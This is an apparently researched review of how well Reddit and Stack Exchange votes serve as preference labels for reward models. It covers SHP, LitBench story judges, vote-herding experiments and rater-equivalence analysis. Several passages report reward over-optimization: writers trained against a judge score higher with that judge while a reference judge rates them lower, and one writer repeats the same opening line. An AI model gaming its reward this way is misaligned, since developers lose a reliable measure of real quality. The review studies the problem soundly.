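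| Final training data | Pairs | PPE-Human, without and with | Mathematics (PPE), without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | about 7,000 | 64.8, 66.7 | 69.9, 77.2 |
| UltraFeedback | about 100,000 | 65.1, 66.9 | 72.8, 78.2 |
| RLHFlow | about 800,000 | 68.1, 68.9 | 79.4, 83.0 |

The gains shrink as the final dataset grows, which fits the earlier results from Askell and colleagues. A few scores fell, including the RM-Bench mathematics score, which dropped from 87.8 to 86.2 with the largest dataset. In a full RLHF run, a reward model first trained on votes raised the trained model's score on the team's own coding benchmark from 56.6 to 64.5, but its score for open-ended questions rose only from 70.3 to 71.4.

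Votes seem to help most in mathematics and coding, but Wang and colleagues point out that automatic checks can already supply a reward for much of that work. More votes made no difference on subjective questions, where reward models remain hard to replace.

### Why did Reddit do worse?

Subject matter can't explain much of the gap, even though Stack Exchange and the benchmarks both contain a lot of programming and mathematics. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on Stack Exchange without its main programming and mathematics sites. That model scored 62.7% on PPE-Human and 72.3% on RM-Bench, almost the same as the model trained on all of Stack Exchange. The mathematics-only model did just as well on general human preferences.

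Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences carry over between topics within a forum, which seems to contradict Stanford's warning about unrelated subreddits. They could both be right, because Stack Exchange's sites share a format and fairly strict standards for answers, while each subreddit has its own rules and sense of humour. The experiments also differed in size. Wang and colleagues used a larger model, and Stanford's r/askculinary data has only about 46,000 training pairs.

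Exposure bias probably isn't the main cause either, at least not by itself. The appendix to *WorldPM* gives detailed pairing rules only for Stack Exchange, where acceptance by the asker counted as one extra upvote. It describes no timestamp rule for any of the forums, so the Stack Exchange data did well without one. Exposure bias could still do more damage on Reddit, where a busy thread may attract most of its readers within a day.

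The choice of subreddits is a more likely explanation. SHP uses subreddits selected for helpful answers, and Askell and colleagues also had a list, though a looser one. Wang and colleagues don't mention selecting subreddits. If they sampled Reddit broadly, many of their pairs would compare jokes, reactions to news or remarks about a picture, and a model trained on those would learn little about what makes a good answer. The 55.1% may therefore reflect Reddit as a whole more than the subreddits in SHP.

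An experiment on Quora also suggests that the problem lies in the pairs themselves. The team scored both answers in each pair with an existing reward model and removed the pairs where its ranking differed from the votes. Training on the remaining pairs raised the Quora model from 60.9% to 74.4% on RM-Bench and from 69.0% to 85.4% on RewardBench, about level with Stack Exchange. The same filter made little difference for Stack Exchange, and the team doesn't report trying it on Reddit.

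This doesn't prove that Quora's voters were wrong, because the filter keeps pairs that agree with an existing reward model, and a model trained on them partly learns to copy that reward model. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on the Stack Exchange pairs the filter had rejected, it preferred the wrong answer about as reliably as the other models preferred the right one. They take this as a sign that the rejected pairs reflect real preferences and not random noise. But the filter rejected those pairs because they disagreed with a reward model that does well on these benchmarks, so a model trained on them was always likely to do badly.

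SHP-2 would allow a fairer comparison of the two sites because it applies the same timestamp rule to pairs from selected subreddits and from Stack Exchange. A researcher could train a separate model on an equal number of pairs from each site and test both models on the same five benchmarks. If the gap mostly disappeared, the selection of subreddits would be the likely explanation.

### How researchers use SHP now

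Researchers now often use SHP as one of several datasets for testing a training method. To save memory, for example, Sidahmed and colleagues adjusted less than 0.1% of a model's parameters in both stages of RLHF. On SHP, their reward model reached 82.2% accuracy, against 83.2% with full training. An LLM judge preferred the trained model's answers to a baseline's 61.3% of the time, against 63.0% with full training. They did not correct these win rates for length, a correction that had removed the apparent gains from SHP in two of the earlier studies.

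*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* is a 2026 example. It includes SHP, although its main experiments use the TL;DR comparisons, Anthropic's chatbot data and a set of AI-labelled comparisons named UltraFeedback. The researchers train a very small model on 30% of the human labels, have it label the remaining pairs, and then train a larger model on those labels. Each pair's weight is

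$$C = 2\,(p - 0.5)$$

where $p$ is the small model's probability for the response it prefers. A pair it is unsure about, with a probability of 55%, gets a weight of 0.1, while one with a probability of 95% gets 0.9.

In the main experiments, this method scored about 69% on average, compared with 66% for training on the human labels for the same pairs. The small models had agreed with the human labels in Anthropic's data only 63% to 69% of the time. The method may work because it gives little weight to pairs whose labels are hard to predict from the text, which include many of the noisy pairs. If so, it would be useful for votes, because a developer can't ask voters to recheck their choices.

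The score in that study is the share of cases in which an existing reward model rated the trained model's answer above the starting model's. Reward models tend to share certain biases, such as favoring longer answers, so a method that trains on one reward model's ratings may look better than it is when another reward model grades the results.

Stanford recommends SteamSHP both as a reward model and for evaluating generated text. A researcher who trains a model on SHP and then grades it with SteamSHP is using the same Reddit votes twice. If the winning comments in SHP tend to be longer because of the timestamp rule, the trained model would learn to write longer answers, and SteamSHP would score those answers higher for their length. Testing on new threads wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same rule produced the labels there too. Human judges, or a reward model trained on other data,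 would be needed to show whether the answers had become more helpful.

SteamSHP is poorly suited to judging current models because the question and both answers have to fit within 512 tokens, and a single chatbot answer is often longer than that.

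## Can votes on stories teach a model to judge creative writing?

Developers can automatically check a mathematical answer, but not the quality of a short story. A good reward model would therefore be especially useful for fiction, but also especially hard to identify. Since 2025, researchers have used Reddit votes to train and test models that judge stories.

### Why r/WritingPrompts?

Several people often answer the same prompt on r/WritingPrompts, so one thread can contain several stories with the same premise, written for the same readers. A story can't be checked against a correct answer, and readers' enjoyment is a large part of what makes it good. Whether a cooking tip works doesn't depend on what voters think of it, so votes measure quality more directly on r/WritingPrompts than on r/askculinary, at least as r/WritingPrompts users judge it.

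*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turns these votes into 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. All the training stories were posted before 2023, and all the test stories after January 2, 2023. This split prevents overlap between the two sets and makes it less likely that the models being tested had already seen the test stories. However, it also means that some people may have written their test stories with help from a chatbot.

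The subreddit has more than a million stories, enough for LitBench to filter them strictly. It kept stories with at least 10 net upvotes, at least 50 words and no more than 2,048 tokens. The winner of each pair also had to lead by at least 25% of its own votes, so its score is at least 1.33 times the loser's. A story with 10 votes, for example, can only lose to one with at least 14. LitBench also uses SHP's timestamp rule, so the winner is always the later story.

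After these steps, the longer story won in 65% of the pairs, so a program could have been right 65% of the time by always picking the longer story. To prevent this, the researchers sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and deleted pairs until longer and shorter winners were balanced, so that judging by length alone would do no better than guessing. For example, if 65 winners were about 200 words longer than the loser and 35 were about 200 words shorter, they would delete 30 of the 65.

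Some readers may have good reasons to prefer a longer story, and balancing removes that preference too. The timestamp rule may also have caused part of the imbalance. Longer stories take longer to write, so people tend to post them later, and the rule admits only winners posted later than the losing story. Fein and colleagues don't test this possibility.

The researchers read 50 pairs of stories to see what the winners had in common. Many had a twist, a clever punchline or wordplay. In one, a tyrant queen wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. Losing stories were often dry or confusing, and one science-fiction story had far too many characters. The losing stories didn't typically have grammatical mistakes or incoherent plots.

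### Predicting which story won

Fein and colleagues compared reward models trained on LitBench with LLM judges not trained on it. They trained some reward models to score each story using the Bradley–Terry loss. Others were generative reward models, which read both stories and output "A" or "B", as SteamSHP does.

| Judge | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Trained Bradley–Terry model (Llama, 8B) | 78% |
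| Trained generative model, verdict only | 78% |
| Trained generative model, reasoning first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

Training on votes mattered more than model size. Generative models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on votes, did about as well as larger ones and better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the LLM judges in 2025.

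The filters seemed to matter more than the amount of data. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timestamp rule levelled off at 65% accuracy on LitBench. The same model reached 70% when trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timestamp rule but without length balancing, and it strongly favoured the longer story in most cases. The much smaller LitBench training set did better than both.

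This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the filters, because the test pairs were filtered the same way. Every winner in the test set is the later story. If early and late stories differ in style, a model trained without the timestamp rule may have learned to favour early ones, and it would then score lower on this test even if it judged quality just as well. The result therefore shows that filtering helps a model predict votes on similarly filtered pairs, but not that it isolates what readers like.

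Writing out reasons before the verdict lowered accuracy by about six points. Fein and colleagues think the reasoning adds noise. Another possible explanation is that much of what voters like about a story is hard to put into words, and Spangher and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They predicted votes on r/WritingPrompts with two kinds of model. The first used only criteria that can be stated, such as whether the rhythm holds when the story is read aloud, and reached an AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. The second also learned from the full text and the votes, and reached 0.79. Going from 8 criteria to 144 had raised the first model's AUC from 0.61 to 0.67, and the researchers estimate that further criteria would add almost nothing.

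By this measure, stated criteria account for about 57% of what the full model could predict beyond chance. Some of the rest has nothing to do with quality. When the researchers corrected for features they considered spurious, the full model's AUC fell towards 0.73, losing about a fifth of its lead over chance, but a gap between the two models remained.

Other work, however, suggests that reasoning can help models judge fiction. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced a benchmark of writing preferences that removes differences in objective quality. On it, reward models that output a number were right 52.7% of the time, while generative ones that reasoned first were right 81.8% of the time. Accuracy also varied widely by genre, from 18% to 92% for individual models, so average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in any one genre.

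### 78% of votes, 57% of readers

Developers mostly need a reward model to judge AI-written stories. Fein and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts and ranking them with their 8-billion-parameter reward model. They then showed the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked stories to 46 crowd workers in the US and the UK, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The workers chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

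Readers preferred the story the reward model ranked highest of 64 to the one it ranked lowest only 57% of the time, so the model had learned only a little that carried over to new stories. This should be an easy comparison, since no other pair in the set is further apart in the ranking. Readers would probably prefer the top-ranked story to an average one even less often. A developer who generated 64 stories and published the top-ranked one would gain little for the extra computing.

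It would be wrong, though, to say that accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, because the two figures measure different things. The 78% is agreement with a vote total, to which many people contributed, while the 57% is agreement with individual readers, who often disagree with one another. Suppose that 60% of all readers prefer story A to story B, and that 101 of them compare the two independently. A will win the vote about 98% of the time. A perfect judge that always picks A would then agree with the vote 98% of the time and with individual readers only 60% of the time. (Reddit's voters aren't independent, and most don't compare the stories, so this only shows how large the effect could be.)

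The stories also differed. LitBench contains human writing with clear differences in votes, while the 64 AI stories were probably all similar in style. The paid crowd workers may not share the tastes of r/WritingPrompts users. Fein and colleagues note that male, educated and middle-aged people are reportedly overrepresented on Reddit, and that the votes reflect their tastes.

The study can't show how much each of these differences contributed. Having the same crowd workers judge pairs of Reddit stories from the test set would help. If they agreed with the votes only about 60% of the time too, the switch from vote totals to individual readers would explain most of the difference. If they agreed much more often, it would be more likely that the reward model works poorly on AI-written stories.

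### Using a vote-trained judge to train a writer

In reinforcement learning, the reward model judges stories that keep changing as the writer learns. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied whether the judges that are most accurate on fixed pairs also train the best writers. Their experiment has several layers:

1. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 LitBench pairs. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs.
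2. The reference judge labelled further pairs of Reddit stories, and the researchers trained smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its choices.
3. Each small judge then trained a writer. The writer produced two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO made the writer more likely to produce stories like the winner. The next pair came from the updated writer.
4. The reference judge compared the writers' stories at different stages of training, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

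The small answer-only judges learned by supervised fine-tuning to output "A" or "B". The small thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the right verdict. Reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference from 60% to 83%, while imitating a larger model's reasoning raised it only to 65%. Fein and colleagues had also trained their model to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4.1, so their poor result may come from how they taught the model to reason.

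Thinking judges were more accurate at every size. But answer-only judges trained the better writer in seven of the eight settings that the researchers compared directly:

| Writer size | Judge size | Answer-only lead at peak, in Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
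| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Three of the eight intervals include zero, and none accounts for variation between training runs.

Accuracy also poorly predicted which version of a judge from a single training run would train the best writer. Raychev and colleagues saved one thinking judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a writer. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than a later version with 82.3%.

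Stiennon and colleagues had found over-optimization with summaries, and it appeared here too. In one run with a thinking judge, that judge's rating of the writer rose from 1,808 to 1,972 late in training, while the rating based on the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. On average, writers trained by thinking judges lost 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges.

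### How can a more accurate judge be a worse teacher?

Accuracy counts mistakes, but a writer's training also depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Let $\Delta$ be how much more the writer has raised the log-probability of the better story than that of the worse one, relative to the starting model. With the right label, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula that turns a difference into a probability. With the wrong label, it is $-\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The gradients of the two losses, which determine how training changes the model, differ by

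$$\nabla \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta \, \nabla \Delta$$

The term $\nabla \Delta$ varies from pair to pair, in both size and direction, so some wrong labels do much more damage than others.

A judge that was wrong on 15% of pairs, always in favour of a story that ends with a moral, could be worse for training a writing model than one that was wrong on 20% at random. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but the biased judge's mistakes all push the model in the same direction, and it may soon end every story with a moral.

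Judges also affect which pairs a writer learns from. The researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the two verdicts conflicted, to guard against a preference for whichever story came first. The writer therefore learns less about kinds of story that the judge ranks inconsistently. The accuracy figures come from pairs of human-written stories, so they don't measure either effect on the writer's own output.

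Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but didn't measure it. They also suggest that a thinking judge, which is rewarded only for its verdict, may learn reasoning that works on Reddit stories but becomes unreliable on a writer's new stories. Their experiment can't show that reasoning itself was the problem, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently.

Their main warning concerns the reference judge, which is itself only a model of votes on human-written stories. A writer's high rating therefore reflects that model's preferences, and no person rated the stories. The earlier reward model from Fein and colleagues agreed with votes at nearly the same rate, but its preferences among AI stories matched readers' only slightly better than chance. The reference judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, and the small judges are Qwen3 models too, so it may share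 some preferences with the answer-only small judges. When the researchers had a different and much larger Qwen3 model compare stories from two of the settings, those from answer-only training won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to be conclusive.

A high rating didn't require much variety either. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter writer and an answer-only judge of the same size, 94% of the writer's stories at its peak had the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt can't detect this repetition across prompts, but people would notice it after reading a few stories.

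### LitBench in 2026

Researchers now use LitBench both as a test and as training data, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *EnGRICH*. They trained judge models to write a critique before choosing, and rewarded good critiques as well as correct choices. Their 60,000 training pairs included some from LitBench, and they tested their judges and several public reward models on seven benchmarks.

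| Model | LitBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | 69.8% | 63.8% |
| EnGRICH (Gemma 3, 12B) | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 67.0% | 63.1% |
| EnGRICH (Qwen3, 4B) | 65.7% | 69.2% |
| RM-R1-14B | 65.1% | 69.8% |
| UniRRM-14B | 63.1% | 71.2% |
| CE-RM-4B | 57.4% | 66.1% |

None of these models comes close to the 78% that Fein and colleagues got from an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on LitBench. General skill at judging answers doesn't seem to help much with predicting story votes, since the model with the best average is near the bottom on LitBench and the one with the best LitBench score has a poor average. Rewarding the critiques raised the larger EnGRICH model's LitBench score slightly, from 67.2% to 69.6%.

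Other projects use Reddit stories but don't label pairs by votes. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) ranks stories by score and keeps 25,000 high-scoring ones as examples for a writing model, then uses a Gemini model to compare stories during reinforcement learning. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) took about 30,000 human stories, had a language model rewrite each one with a deliberate flaw, such as a worse ending, and labelled the human version as better. They took their popularity labels from readership figures on Douban, a Chinese website. They also found that existing reward models tend to favour AI-written stories over human ones. LitBench can't reveal this fault because its labels only compare stories posted by Reddit users.

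LitBench's labels come from Reddit votes, and no expert compared the stories, but the labels are sometimes misdescribed. *UniCreative* (2026), which presents a method for training models to write stories, calls them "expert-annotated preferences".

The wording of a judge's prompt can cause a similar confusion. Fein and colleagues tried six prompts for LLM judges and kept the most accurate one for each family of models. Three of the six asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. Predicting votes is a different task from deciding which story is better. A judge might rate one story as more original and still correctly predict that the other, which ends with a joke, will get more upvotes. Researchers can check that prediction when both stories were posted on Reddit, but AI-written stories that nobody posted have no votes to check it against.

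Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) used a judge of this kind in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*. They trained language models to stop echoing users' opinions, to see whether this made the models more creative. Their judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on all 43,827 LitBench pairs to predict upvotes, chose the altered Llama model's stories over the original's 88.2% of the time, and the altered Qwen model's 70.5% of the time. Ling and colleagues call these figures creativity win rates, but the judge was predicting which stories would be more popular on Reddit.

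Ling and colleagues support their use of the judge by citing its agreement with votes in LitBench, which is above 75% for models of this type. That figure comes from human stories, and the nearest evidence for AI stories is the 57% from the crowd workers. They also had Claude 4.5 Sonnet score the stories against a creative writing rubric, on which the altered Llama model improved much less, from 40.2 to 42.0. Another version scored slightly higher on the rubric, at 42.6, but won only 68.8% of the comparisons by predicted upvotes.

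## Do Reddit scores match what people prefer when asked independently?

A reward model that predicted Reddit votes perfectly would reproduce the faults in those votes. Readers usually see a comment's score and its place on the page before they vote, so early votes may influence later ones. Researchers have measured this influence by adding votes at random. They have also tested whether people shown pairs of Reddit posts without scores choose the one that got more votes.

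### What one random vote does

A comment with a high early score may collect more votes because it is good or because the score influences voters. To separate these effects, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly chose which of 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit got an extra vote (*Social influence bias*, 2013). Comments that received an added upvote finished with ratings 25% higher on average. According to MIT News, the next viewer was 32% more likely to upvote them.

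An added downvote made little difference in the end because some people followed it with more downvotes while others corrected it with upvotes, and the two reactions cancelled out (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). The team found little sign that the added votes had merely attracted a different kind of voter, such as people who upvote most things, so at least some voters seem to have changed their opinions. Upward herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

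Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and assigned it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, with equal probability. The program cast the vote after a random delay of up to an hour and recorded the post's score four days later. A second program did the same for the newest comment on a post that was rising in popularity. The researchers subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups, so any remaining difference came from other people's votes.

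| | One added upvote | One added downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score of posts | 11.0% higher | 5.2% lower |
| Average final score of comments | No significant change | 37.4% lower |

The post experiment covered 93,019 posts. For comments, the paper gives two sample sizes, 128,316 in the introduction and 96,486 in the table of groups. They differ by 31,830, exactly the size of the downvoted group, so the introduction probably counts that group twice. Each comment group should have about 32,000 comments, but the upvoted group has 35,704 and the untouched group has 28,952, a gap far too large to be chance. If the program lost more comments from one group than from another, the comment results could be somewhat inaccurate.

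Averages summarize Reddit scores poorly because one very high score can raise the average of a whole group. Most comments never received any votes, and at least half of the posts finished with a score of 2 or less, while a few scored in the thousands. Glenski and Weninger therefore repeated the comparison without the top 1% of scores, and also used tests that depend less on extreme values. Downvoted comments still scored lower. But the latter tests also found a difference between upvoted and untouched comments, so the effect of an upvote on comments is better described as unclear than as zero.

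*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report on the posts alone, also gives the median score, which a few very high-scoring posts can't distort. An added upvote left the median at 2, while an added downvote lowered it to 1.

Page order probably explains why one downvote had a lasting negative effect on Reddit but not in the earlier experiment. The other site listed comments by time, so a downvoted comment kept its place and later readers could offset the downvote. Reddit ranked comments by votes and showed only the top 200, so a single early downvote in a busy thread could hide a comment from people who would have upvoted it. Glenski and Weninger suggest this explanation but couldn't test it because they hadn't recorded where each comment appeared on the page.

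Their result therefore isn't a pure measure of herding. It combines the influence of a visible score with exposure bias, and a vote pair can suffer from both. Suppose two comments are equally good and one gets a stray early downvote. If it loses 37% of its score, the score ratio is about 1.6, which a developer could easily mistake for a mild preference. (This is only a rough guide, since the 37% is an average over very unequal comments.)

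### Asking people who can't see the scores

Reddit scores may contain a lot of information about what people like, even though they are easy to disturb. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) measured how much information they contain, using an online game. Players saw two images from one subreddit, with their titles but not their scores, and chose the one they preferred. They also guessed which image had the higher score on Reddit, and the game then revealed the answer. The guessing was mainly meant to make the game fun.

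In early 2017, 2,660 players gave 20,674 preferences on 400 pairs of images, about 50 per pair. The images came from eight subreddits, including r/aww, r/funny and r/photocritique. The researchers used the majority choice in each pair as their measure of what people really prefer.

The image with the higher Reddit score won the majority in 68.0% of pairs, with a margin of error of 4.6 points, compared with 50% for guessing. When one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit by score and the other was in the bottom half, the higher-scoring image won nearly 90% of the time. Few pairs had gaps this large, so the 90% is less certain than the overall figure. Score differences within the top quarter had very little bearing on which image won. The team left out pairs in which both images were in the bottom half because players in early tests complained that those were too hard.

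Even perfect scores wouldn't have matched the majority every time. If 55% of all possible players prefer one image, a random group of 51 will favour it only about 76% of the time. Many of the pairs were probably this close, since the players agreed strongly on only about a tenth of them. But even where agreement was high, the scores matched the majority only about 75% of the time, compared with 60% where it was low. Random variation in close pairs therefore explains only some of the mismatch.

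Individual players' preferences matched the Reddit scores only 54.0% of the time. Their guesses about the scores were right 60.6% of the time, so players had some idea of how Reddit voters' tastes differed from their own. Heavy Reddit users guessed no better than people who didn't use the site.

A match of 54% is low, but people also disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This fell to 58.6% when they had originally called one answer only slightly better. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines a dataset in which two experts judged each pair of model answers, and finds that they disagreed 50.1% of the time. The experts could also call a pair a tie, so this rate doesn't mean they were choosing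 at random. No ranking could match every individual's choice when people differ this much.

The game's players may not have been typical of the voters, either. Glenski and colleagues recruited mostly through Reddit, but many players came from a subreddit about web games, and some judged images posted years earlier. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from real differences in taste between players and voters.

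### How many raters is a Reddit score worth?

A developer can't decide from a figure of 68% whether to use votes or pay a few people. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) offers a more practical measure called rater equivalence, the number of independent raters whose combined answers predict another person's choice as well as the signal being tested does.

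They test predictions against individuals rather than the majority, because someone who disagrees with the majority on a matter of taste isn't wrong. Scoring against individuals also gives more credit for getting a 90–10 preference right than a 55–45 one, while scoring against the majority counts them equally.

Suppose that in every pair, 70% of people prefer one image, but you don't know which. You ask one rater, who picks image A. There is now a 70% chance that A is the favourite, so the probability that the next person picks A is

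$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

If you ask two raters and they agree, the probability rises to 64%. If they split, it is 50%.

To compare these predictions, give each one a score of 1 plus log₂ of the probability it assigned to the next person's actual choice. This is the same calculation, in bits, as for usable information, and a prediction of 50% scores zero. Averaging over many pairs gives:

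| Basis for the prediction | Average score, in bits |
|---|---|
| One rater | 0.019 |
| Two raters | 0.032 |
| Three raters | 0.043 |
| A ranking that matches the next person 60% of the time | 0.029 |

The ranking has a rater equivalence of 1.77, which means you could match it by having two people each judge 77% of the pairs and one person judge the rest.

Resnick and colleagues applied this method to the GuessTheKarma data. Their best prediction from Reddit's scores was a 57.8% chance that a person would choose the left image if it had the higher score, and 42.8% if it had the lower one. This implies a somewhat better match with individuals than the 54.0% in the original paper, perhaps because the two papers counted the judgments differently. The rater equivalence was 2.39, so asking three people would have provided more information than Reddit's scores about which image the next person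 would prefer, even though most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes.

For comparison, the same method gave 7.63 for a program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, after the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match how often people saw an attack. A program that judged the credibility of news events scored 0.48, which is worse than asking one person.

The GuessTheKarma analysis also gives a figure much more favorable to Reddit, 11.41 raters. This figure comes from a different way of combining the raters' answers, which uses the share of raters who chose an image as the probability that the next person will choose it. If you ask one rater and they pick A, this rule predicts A with near certainty. In the 70–30 example, the right prediction is 58%. A prediction of 99% would score −1.8 bits on average, far worse than predicting 50% without asking anyone.

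Small panels therefore do terribly under this rule, and a panel needs more than eleven raters to match Reddit. The 2.39 comes from a rule that uses the other pairs to estimate how often the next person agrees after a given set of answers. Resnick and colleagues prove that, with enough data, no rule for combining the answers does better on this kind of score. The lower figure is fairer because the higher one mostly reflects poor use of the raters' answers.

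### The case that popularity tracks quality

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, reached a more favourable conclusion about Reddit. Stoddard defined a post's quality as the score it would get if every post were shown to the same number of people, with scores hidden. Since nobody can observe this directly, Stoddard estimated it from how quickly posts collected votes at different places on the page.

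The study recorded the top 500 posts in several large subreddits every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. In Stoddard's model, the expected number of votes for post $i$ in a ten-minute period $t$ is

$$\exp\left(p_{it} + q_i + \beta_{\text{age}} \, \text{age}_{it} + \beta_{\text{score}} \log S_{it}\right)$$

Here $p_{it}$ is the effect of the post's position, $q_i$ determines how fast the post collects votes given the other terms, and $S_{it}$ is its visible score. The two $\beta$ terms measure how much age and the visible score matter. If posts typically get a third as many votes at position 40 as at position 10, then 30 votes at position 40 count as much as 90 at position 10. For Reddit, Stoddard also adjusted each post's quality estimate to account for its split of upvotes and downvotes.

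To check the method, Stoddard used MusicLab, an earlier experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. In eight separate copies of the site, visitors saw the songs ordered by previous downloads. In a ninth, the order was random and the download counts were hidden. Stoddard fitted the model to the first eight copies and predicted downloads in the ninth. The predictions were too low overall but otherwise fit the actual downloads very well.

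The correlation between a Reddit post's estimated quality and its score ranged from 0.54 in r/worldnews to 0.75 in r/todayilearned, with r/pics at 0.63. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.) Mediocre posts rarely became the most popular, and very good posts rarely scored low.

These numbers are closer to GuessTheKarma's than the conclusions are. If quality and score follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.63 means that the better of two random posts has the higher score about 72% of the time. The full range of 0.54 to 0.75 corresponds to about 69% to 78%. GuessTheKarma's 68% came from pairs that often had similar scores, which are harder to rank correctly. This level of accuracy can be good enough for browsing the top of a subreddit but too low for someone who needs a correct label for every pair.

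Stoddard's estimates also depend on the model being right, because quality and popularity come from the same votes. Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues later point out that without an independent measure of preference, it's unclear how well the model must fit to show that votes are informative.

The study also covers only posts that got a reasonable amount of attention. The median Reddit post in the data had 38 votes, and many others disappeared too quickly to be included. Luck can make a large difference at this stage on Hacker News, a similar site for technology news. Stoddard compared articles that entered the main ranking there within half an hour of being posted, with exactly three upvotes. Those that happened to start on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that started on the second. A good post that starts on the second page may therefore never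 get enough votes to measure its quality.

### What about written answers?

GuessTheKarma's 68% may not apply to SHP, because SHP contains comments rather than pictures and its builders filtered the pairs. People might agree more about answers than about photographs, since a cooking tip, for example, either works or doesn't. SHP's timestamp rule also removes some of the advantage of being early, though it doesn't remove herding, as Stanford's documentation warns. But comments take longer to read than pictures take to view, and voters may skip long answers near the bottom of the page. It's hard to predict which of these differences matters most.

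The closest evidence on text comes from Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They hired people with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields to compare answers from r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians. Some pairs had a highly upvoted answer and one with fewer upvotes. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and explained their choices in writing. In these pairs, they preferred the answer with more upvotes 62.4% of the time, averaged across the fields.

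| Field | Experts | Preferred the answer with more upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 80% |
| Biology | 3 | 77% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 70% |
| Economics | 2 | 60% |
| Law | 1 | 60% |
| Physics | 2 | 50% |
| Technology | 1 | 40% |

With only about 65 pairs, the average could easily be 12 points too high or too low, and the figures for single fields are mostly noise. The technology result comes from one person's view of about ten pairs. Still, the average is similar to the one for images, even though the experts had plenty of time and were judging answers in their own field. Disagreement among the experts probably isn't the whole explanation, because the two physicists agreed with each other moderately well, but the votes predicted their choices no better than chance.

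Xu and colleagues chose the pairs by upvotes and don't describe a timestamp rule like SHP's, so SHP's pairs might match independent preferences better. Experts may also value different things from the general readers who vote on r/explainlikeimfive.

There doesn't seem to be a published study in which paid raters rejudged SHP's pairs with the scores hidden. Even recent work such as *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* relies on SteamSHP for its results on four of SHP's subreddits. SteamSHP was trained on SHP's Reddit votes, so it can't be used to check whether those votes match what people prefer when asked independently.

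The missing study would be fairly cheap. A researcher could draw 500 pairs from SHP across a range of score ratios and have ten people judge each one. That is 5,000 judgments, less than a tenth of the number Stiennon and colleagues collected for TL;DR summaries. The researcher could then measure how quickly agreement rises with the score ratio and calculate the rater equivalence of SHP's labels directly.

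### Can the votes be corrected?

The easiest remedy is to keep only pairs with a large gap in votes. GuessTheKarma supports this, since scores were most reliable when a top image was paired with one from the bottom half. But GuessTheKarma measured the gap by rank within a subreddit, while SHP records the ratio of the two scores. Scores of 4,000 and 2,000 have a ratio of 2, but in most subreddits both would rank near the top, where GuessTheKarma found that score differences meant little. Scores of 10 and 5 have the same ratio and may be further apart in rank. A developer with enough scores from the subreddit to calculate rank could filter by that instead.

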